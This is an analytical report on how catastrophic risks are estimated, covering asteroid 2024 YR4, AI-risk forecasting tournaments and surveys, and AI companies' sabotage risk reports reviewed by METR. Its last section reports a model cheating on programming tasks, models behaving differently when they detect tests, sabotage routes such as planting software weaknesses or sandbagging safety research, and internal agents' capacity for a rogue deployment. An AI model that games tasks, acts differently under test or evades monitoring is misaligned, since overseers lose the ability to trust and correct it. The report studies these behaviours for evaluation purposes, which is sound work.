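The Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have measured the asteroid's distance so precisely that the asteroid might never have reached level 3 or alarmed the public. Astronomers would have known more about the asteroid's course, though the course itself would have been the same.

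### The Moon and an outdated number

As the danger to the Earth disappeared, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to 4.3%. An impact there could throw out debris that would threaten satellites. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how a team found two brief opportunities for the James Webb Space Telescope to see it in February 2026. On 5 March, NASA (2026) ruled out an impact and said that the asteroid would pass about 21,200 km from the lunar surface. The announcement reflected a more precise prediction of the asteroid's path, not a change in its orbit.

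Almost seven months later, the bdnews24.com article *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit* (2026) still gave the 4.3% chance and said that Webb would try to observe the asteroid before 2028. An agency that withdraws an estimate can't assume that the old one will stop circulating, even if it announces the correction prominently, as NASA and ESA both did.

### NASA's review of its own response

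In March 2025, NASA's planetary defence office ordered a review of the 2024 YR4 episode. Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the office, interviewed 36 specialists and went through 900 emails, along with briefings, messages and 70 major news articles.

Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success", because NASA and ESA released accurate information openly. Most of the coverage was factual. The main exception was a newspaper that redrew a fairly accurate map of possible impact sites posted by an amateur scientist, adding several countries to the danger zone. Some smaller papers copied the new version. NASA had asked outside organisations not to publish such maps, saying they would contain large errors and leave out all the space where the asteroid could pass safely. But outsiders could calculate the zone from public data, and they drew maps when NASA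 did not provide one.

NASA was also slower than ESA to publish. Its staff needed approval from their chain of command before posting a summary online, even when the underlying numbers were already public on another NASA website. Borzych estimates that efforts to agree on a single message delayed information by a few days at most. A few news outlets wrongly concluded that NASA was not engaged. Staff at NASA's calculation centre suggested approving a standard set of facts in advance, such as the current probability, the asteroid's size and when observers could next see it.

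The review is a useful account of what happened inside the agencies, and it reports some failures, such as that nobody alerted the operators of NASA's Goldstone radar in time to observe the asteroid. But NASA was reviewing its own work, and Kelly Fast, who coordinated the response, was one of the two officials who commissioned the review. The people interviewed also worked in planetary defence. Universe Today also concluded that the system had worked "exactly as intended", but its article summarised a paper led by an ESA scientist who had taken part.

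The evidence behind the verdict on public relations also doesn't show that people understood the warning. Counts of accurate articles, or of articles that credited NASA, measure press coverage, not how readers understood a 3.1% chance or whether the sudden fall to zero made them less likely to believe the next alert. Surveys and randomised studies of trust are better suited to those questions.

### Have the probabilities been right?

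Small asteroids provide the most direct test of impact probabilities, because some have hit Earth soon after astronomers spotted them. On 6 October 2008 astronomers discovered 2008 TC3, which was 2 to 4 metres wide. The monitoring systems calculated an impact probability of about 100%, and the asteroid hit about 20 hours after its discovery.

An early impact probability can depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions, even though the physics is well understood. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) recalculated the probability for asteroid 2008 TC3 from its first four observations, which covered 43 minutes. The results ranged from 0.35% to 67%, depending on what the analysts assumed about likely orbits and how much they trusted the measurements. With seven observations over 99 minutes, the probability was at least 96% under every set of assumptions. For 2014 AA, another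 asteroid that hit Earth, three observations over 28 minutes gave anything from 0.3% to 84%.

These cases show that the method identifies a collision once there is enough data. They are little evidence of whether asteroids with a 3% chance of impact hit 3% of the time, which is what an official needed to know in February 2025. Only two asteroids have reached level 3 or above in the past 25 years, Apophis with a peak of 2.7% and 2024 YR4 with 3.1%. Neither will hit on the date in question, but if both estimates were exactly right, there was a 94% chance that both would miss.

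D'Abramo argues that the published impact probabilities for newly discovered asteroids are far too alarming. D'Abramo compares how many asteroids of a given size hit the Earth with how many the monitoring systems list as possible impactors. By this comparison, fewer than one in a million listed asteroids about the size of Apophis would hit, but the systems gave Apophis a 1 in 38 chance. However, the one in a million is an average over every listed asteroid of that size, and most are never given a probability close to 1 in 38. Using the average for Apophis would mean ignoring nearly everything astronomers had measured about its orbit.

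A harder question is how often the base rate implies such alarms should occur. D'Abramo's formula for the number of impacts per year by asteroids at least D metres wide is 20 × D^(−2.4). For asteroids at least 300 metres wide, this gives one impact every 44,000 years. If one in 38 such alarms is followed by an impact, astronomers should see an alarm like the one for Apophis at most about once every 1,160 years. But they saw one within a few years of starting systematic monitoring.

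That could mean the estimate was too high, but there is a good alternative explanation. In 2029 Apophis will pass closer to the Earth than many satellites do, which is itself very rare for an asteroid of its size. The alarm for 2024 YR4 was less surprising. Farnocchia puts the average interval between impacts by asteroids of that size at about 5,000 years, so a 1% alarm should come up about once in 50 years.

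Astronomers can also test the error margins behind a probability without waiting for an impact. When they find an asteroid again after losing sight of it, they can compare its position with the one they predicted. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports observations that allowed such a comparison in 2026. If astronomers regularly underestimated their errors, too many asteroids would turn up outside the stated margins. They can repeat this check on any asteroid they lose and find again, so they can build a track record from thousands of asteroids that pose no threat.

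### What AI assessors cannot copy

Astronomers can simulate a thousand virtual asteroids because they know the laws of motion and the typical errors of their telescopes. Nobody has equations for predicting a catastrophe from an AI model's test results. An analyst could still simulate a thousand possible futures, but the share that ended in catastrophe would mostly reflect the analyst's own assumptions. AI assessors are in a position closer to that of astronomers who had only the first 43 minutes of data on 2008 TC3, except that they can't count on getting conclusive data within the next hour.

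The officials who dealt with 2024 YR4 could wait for better data because they knew roughly when it would arrive. Officials responding to a warning about AI usually have no such date. An asteroid also stays in its orbit while people study it, but a developer may change an AI system during an assessment, and the system may behave differently when it detects a test.

NASA and ESA had no commercial interest in a low estimate of the asteroid's impact probability. If their interests pushed them in either direction, it was probably towards alarm, since the NASA review recommends more staff for planetary defence. An AI company does have a commercial interest in a low estimate, because it calculates the risk of its own product and the result may determine whether it can release that product. A company whose estimate came out at 0.99%, just under a 1% limit, would have a strong reason not to check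 it again. Outsiders could not easily check it either, because much of the evidence would be confidential.

Regulators could still borrow the astronomers' rule about searches that find nothing. If a company's tests found no dangerous ability, the company would have to show that they probably would have found one that was there before counting the result as evidence of safety.

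## Expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and risk models for AI catastrophe

AI has no equivalent of the astronomers' equations, so most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from asking people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) gave probabilities on 59 questions. They also wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for persuading each other.

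The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%. The specialists' median for catastrophe was about four times as high, and the AI experts' median for extinction was 3%. Individual answers varied much more than these medians. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or higher and another quarter put it at 0.25% or lower.

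Forecasters argued largely about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive within the forecast period. Doubters pointed to decades of missed predictions. Others thought that killing nearly everyone would be too hard even for a hostile AI, since about two million people live in the Sahara alone and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Forecasters who gave higher figures cited the speed of recent progress, engineered pathogens, and the temptation to put AI in charge of critical systems for the sake of efficiency.

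The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. The people who scored best on this measure gave lower estimates of the risk. That is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them already knew how their colleagues thought. Narayanan and Kapoor add that anyone who enters a similar tournament now can score well by staying close to the published medians.

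### Why months of argument changed few minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if the participants had sifted the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts won't be proved wrong in their lifetimes. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. That evidence concerns only one side, so it doesn't explain why the sceptics also kept their views.

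Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, blamed the format, which he thought spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also could not get colleagues who saw AI as the latest round of hype to look closely at why he disagreed.

The institute's next project partly tested that explanation, because it dealt only with AI. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned forecasters worked together to find out why they disagreed about existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so more time on the subject had barely reduced their disagreement.

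The two groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Most of the disagreement came from broader views about how the world works, and no single test result is strong evidence for or against those views.

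### How the definition changes the answer

The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. An AI catastrophe was again defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts estimated the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 in a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their median estimate was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one.

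The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Unusually, the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts. Both groups thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031.

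A third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

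The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

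| Study | Event | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity in five years | 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13% |
| 2023 collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| 2026 panel, experts | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity in five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
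| 2026 panel, experts | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

The Delphi study's figures for 2030 are at least ten times those of the 2026 panel, probably in large part because the two define catastrophe differently. The panel's threshold was ten per cent of humanity, which is over 800 million people. The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible. The full scale Saeri and colleagues gave the experts also lists power cuts across several countries, a total surveillance state and global democratic collapse.

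The financial threshold is especially low. A loss of $100 billion counts as "economic collapse" on the scale, but the world economy produces about a thousand times that much in a year. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths are at least a hundred times worse than the financial loss placed at the same level of the scale.

Ordinary crime could come close to this threshold. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, so five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion. AI is responsible for only part of that, but it is unclear from the scale whether the losses must come from a single incident. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they realised that some of the harms already cost more than that every year. They acknowledge that experts may have focused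 on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) gave the public a more alarming account. In it, Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, says there is "at least a 10 per cent chance of more than one million deaths", and then adds the financial and political alternatives, so a hurried reader will remember the deaths. Neil Thompson, another of the study's leaders, says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. They surely would if the risk were a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the experts gave only one figure for each risk, which combined deaths with the alternatives, so nobody can tell how much of it represents deaths.

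Readers can't simply add up the 18 risks, because the categories overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10% chance each, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

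### Who answers, and how the question is worded

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and probably more likely to answer a survey about them. Of the 826 experts whom Saeri and colleagues invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey. The rest of the sample came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 of them assessed each one. Their specialist knowledge makes the answers better informed, but a person who has spent years on one danger may also overrate it. Only nine said they worked at a leading AI developer.

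The 2022 tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement pays unusual attention to human extinction, so this difference could explain part of the gap between the groups' estimates. Alternatively, people who examine the danger closely may become worried and then go to meetings. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

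Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members of Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. That is about twelve times the tournament superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, though a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, the tournament's threshold for catastrophe.

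The wording of a question matters most when probabilities are tiny. When the institute asked members of the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the survey and 1 in 15 million in another. The versions differed in whether people answered with percentages or odds, and in the examples they saw first. People who think in whole percentages will rarely answer below 1%, but those who have just read about lightning strikes may go far lower. Specialists presumably have firmer views, but the way a question is presented can affect them too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

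The Delphi study's format may also have raised its figures. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among listed outcomes tend towards equal shares. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, close to the average for the most dangerous risks. An unsure expert who spread the points roughly evenly would have made catastrophe look quite likely without meaning to.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

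By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, counting each deadline as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. AI had progressed much faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
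|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters clearly did worse than the specialists. The four tests would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same advances in language models lie behind all four. An earlier experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters and machine learning researchers both underestimated progress on AI tests in the experiment's first year. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates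 were still too low.

Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the specialists' results on AI don't show that they are better forecasters in general. They seem to have expected faster technical progress overall, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Both groups easily beat the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

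Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but so far it can't. However, participants differed little in accuracy, which makes any relationship hard to detect, and only a few of the resolved questions were about AI. More questions will resolve in 2030.

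Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but a survey after the tournament suggests that this only partly explains why they thought AI less likely to cause extinction than AI experts did. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters thought AI far less likely to kill everyone than the experts did. AI's Olympiad medals are evidence of how fast AI is improving, but they don't show which group is right about what a very capable AI would do.

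### Numbers built from steps

Some analysts break the question into parts instead of asking for one overall number. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. SaferAI asked specialists, and language models standing in for specialists, to estimate how an AI system with a given score on a cybersecurity test would change each factor.

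An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million:

1,000 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $200 million a year

Now suppose a new AI model attracts 200 more groups, lets each make 15 attempts, and raises the success rate to 3%:

1,200 × 15 × 0.03 × $1 million = $540 million a year

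The AI model is responsible for the extra $340 million. None of the changes is dramatic, but together they nearly triple the damage.

Forecasts of total losses can't show where an increase comes from. In the 2026 panel, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a difference of 52%. An 11% rise in each of the four factors would produce that difference, and so would a 52% rise in any one of them. A government would want to know which factors are rising because the best response may depend on it. If AI mainly brings in new attackers, restricting access to the model might help, but if it mainly makes skilled attackers more successful, better defences probably matter more.

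The method resembles the fault trees engineers use for reactors, but reactor analysts could count how often pumps and valves failed, and cyber analysts have some records of real attacks. Because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, nearly every input to an estimate of the first one is a judgement.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known model of this kind. He gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically. If so, he gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build them, and then a 40% chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems which do. He gave a 65% chance that some of these power-seeking systems would then cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14%. He then gave a 40% chance that humans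 would permanently lose control, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, which brings the total down to about 5%.

Readers can see which of Carlsmith's steps they disagree with, which they couldn't do from the 5% estimate alone. But the number of steps can affect the estimate. One participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that people can't imagine each step properly and drift towards middling probabilities. Someone who gives every step a 60% probability will get about 5% from six steps and 0.2% from twelve, even if both models describe the same danger.

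### Combining uncertain answers

Multiplying best guesses also leaves out how uncertain each one is. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates uses the whole range of plausible values for each step and argues that averages mislead when those ranges span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%.

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and we think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average for each step is 25.5%, and multiplying the averages gives an overall risk of 6.5%. But there is a three in four chance that at least one step has a probability of 1%, which would make the overall risk at most 0.5%. Most of the 6.5% comes from the one case in four where both steps have a probability of 50% and the overall risk is 25%.

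So we probably live in a fairly safe world, but a regulator comparing expected losses should still use 6.5%, because the dangerous case is so much worse. Bates's approach is more useful for deciding whether to do research, because a study that could reveal which case we are in would be very valuable. The 6.5% figure holds only if the two steps are unrelated. If they are always either both likely or both unlikely, the average risk is 12.5%.

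Combining different people's answers raises a similar problem. The Delphi study reports means in its headline, while the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians. If nine experts put a catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 95%, the mean is 10.4% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so the choice between mean and median could change the result a lot. They have published their data, so anyone can recalculate the results.

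Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To combine two forecasts, they convert each probability to odds, take the square root of the product, and convert the result back to a probability. For the 2023 collaboration's final medians of 0.12% and 20%, this gives 1.7%, compared with an ordinary mean of 10%. In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calls the geometric mean a sound default but accepts there is a reasonable case for the ordinary mean.

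The ordinary mean depends almost entirely on the most worried group. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the ordinary mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.05%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on the difference between two very small probabilities, and no track record can show which of those is right. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast on the resolved questions was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's. That supports using medians where people's errors differ, but a median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, as the AI results showed.

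### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

Forecasters can base an estimate on similar past events, as car insurers do. They have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

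Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a tested theory, as they do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than anything in asteroid modelling, and it doesn't address loss of control.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People may still trust a forecaster with a good record, but the record can't show whether the forecaster overestimates the chance of very rare events. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that simply surveying researchers and publishing the average misinforms policymakers. The later Delphi study was more careful because it collected experts'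 reasons and let them revise their answers, but its headline estimate is still an average of judgements with no track record behind them.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already described forecasting tournaments, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies are hard to find.

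But the product manager at Metaculus who answered Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the two also make forecasts, only in words. They say that some policies would help even if the risk is "negligible", and that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Without numbers, readers can't tell how small a "negligible" risk is or how large an increase they mean.

The Metaculus reply also argues that people can usefully forecast unusual events and revise their forecasts as evidence arrives. In December 2021 the site's forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some well-known news outlets were still predicting that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This was a success, though the forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from and could watch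 the troops gather.

An example in the same reply shows how easily people make mistakes with tiny probabilities. A hypothetical forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, which the forecaster gives a 1% chance of happening. Writing these figures down makes it possible to see that they contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the forecaster's starting figure.

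Narayanan and Kapoor also advised anyone who did use these estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because specialists had done worse in past research. Results from the 2022 tournament have since weakened that advice. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the specialists did better on AI.

A reader of their essay raised a different problem, which affects both sides. Forecasters can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 5% might therefore be assuming a great deal of safety work or hardly any. Saeri and colleagues tried to address this by asking about two scenarios, with and without "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards. But they deliberately kept the descriptions short,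 and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This exchange reflects a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof, which a more accurate forecast would not settle. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, so they decline to consider whether forecasts might be too low. Someone who thinks that releasing a powerful AI system exposes others to a danger they never agreed to would put the burden on the developer.

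## AI companies' risk reports and their outside reviewers

Some AI developers now accept part of that burden. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report, a document in which a company argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose. Anthropic judged the risk of "sabotage" by two of its models to be very low but not negligible, and asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to review the argument. By May 2026 METR had reviewed two more of Anthropic's assessments and published its own assessment of four companies.

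### From test results to "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic made such an argument in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in early 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It listed eight ways a model could do this, such as deliberately doing safety research badly, planting weaknesses in software, corrupting the training data of later models or distorting a government's decisions. For each, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 added little risk. METR agreed that if all eight risks were low, the overall risk of sabotage was low too.

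Anthropic supported its conclusion with four general claims:

1. Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals of its own.
2. Tests, monitoring and trial use found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is so limited at secret reasoning and at long, complex plans that it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

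To support the first claim, Anthropic relied partly on Opus 4.6's similarity to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It had also scanned its training tasks for anything that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR accepted the claim with reservations. Anthropic had told METR privately how the two models differed, and METR thought the differences might be too large to infer much about one model from the behaviour of the other. The scan had also failed on 4% of the training tasks, though Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those.

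METR agreed with the second claim, which only describes what Anthropic found. That finding is evidence of safety only if the third claim is also true. METR was "uncertain" about the third claim, the only one of the four it did not accept. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how much this affected its results. METR also knew of enough minor misbehaviour to suspect the tests had missed more. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5.

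If the fourth claim is true, the risk is low even if a model with dangerous goals passed the tests. METR agreed with the claim but found very little evidence for any upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic's monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, had only about 10% coverage, and METR wanted the company to raise that to nearly 100%.

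METR could doubt the third claim and still accept the verdict because the argument doesn't need all four claims to hold. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose Anthropic's training has a 5% chance of producing a model with dangerous goals, the tests miss half of such models, and a model that gets through has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe despite the safeguards:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.025%

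If the tests miss every such model, the risk only doubles, to 0.05%. But if the fourth claim is wrong and a model that gets through has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1.25%. The low estimate in this example depends mostly on the fourth claim, and METR thought the evidence for that claim was thin. As with other pairs of safety arguments, the third and fourth claims could also fail together.

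### Three reviews and what they changed

METR's three reviews differed in what Anthropic let it see and in how much control Anthropic had over publication.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Access | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results, material from the March review |
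| Cuts to Anthropic's public report | Small technical passages | Five passages | None that Anthropic asked METR to assess |
| Anthropic's power over METR's text | Could review it for confidential material; changed nothing | Could veto it; METR reworded one point | Could veto it; changed nothing |
| METR's objections after revisions | Significant ones fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 | METR dropped two significant and six minor ones | METR dropped one significant and one minor one |
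| METR's verdict | Agreed | Agreed, but found subclaims weak | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), explains that METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is useful to monitors only if it is honest. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

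In March 2026 Anthropic cut five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more, though Anthropic could have released some information in one passage with little harm. Readers missed more because Anthropic answered some of METR's objections in private. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. METR wanted to know why before treating this as good news, and dropped the objection after Anthropic gave an explanation that is still not public.

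METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was the most critical of the reviews. It examines Anthropic's argument that its models could not yet automate research, a capability that might speed up the development of dangerous technology. The main evidence was the same survey of 16 staff, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been unanimously in Anthropic's favour even if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%.

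Five of the 16 participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them by direct message and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards ruling out the danger. Apart from the survey, METR argued that AI could speed up research dangerously while people still chose the research's direction.

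Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But it didn't label any of its objections "critical", because it keeps that label for flaws that make it reject a report's conclusion. The summary table therefore shows that METR agreed with the conclusion, even though METR thought the report had failed to support it.

### Evidence that came after the release

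Both reviews of Opus 4.6 relied on evidence from after the model's public release. In March, METR (2026) said it was more confident because the public had used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities. In May, it also had more of its own test results and had still seen no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research.

Public use is good evidence about a model's abilities. Many people try to get as much as they can out of a new model, and someone would probably have noticed if it could do a researcher's job. Public use is weaker evidence about sabotage, because Anthropic's definition concerns actions that lead to a catastrophe later. A weakness that a model planted in software in February might do no visible harm for years.

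This evidence also came too late for the decision to release Opus 4.6. Before releasing a model, a company needs an argument that doesn't depend on months of safe public use, and METR thought Anthropic didn't have one for automated research. If only a company's own staff use a model, there will never be evidence from public use.

### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the models that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not require the companies' approval.

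METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious countermeasures. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

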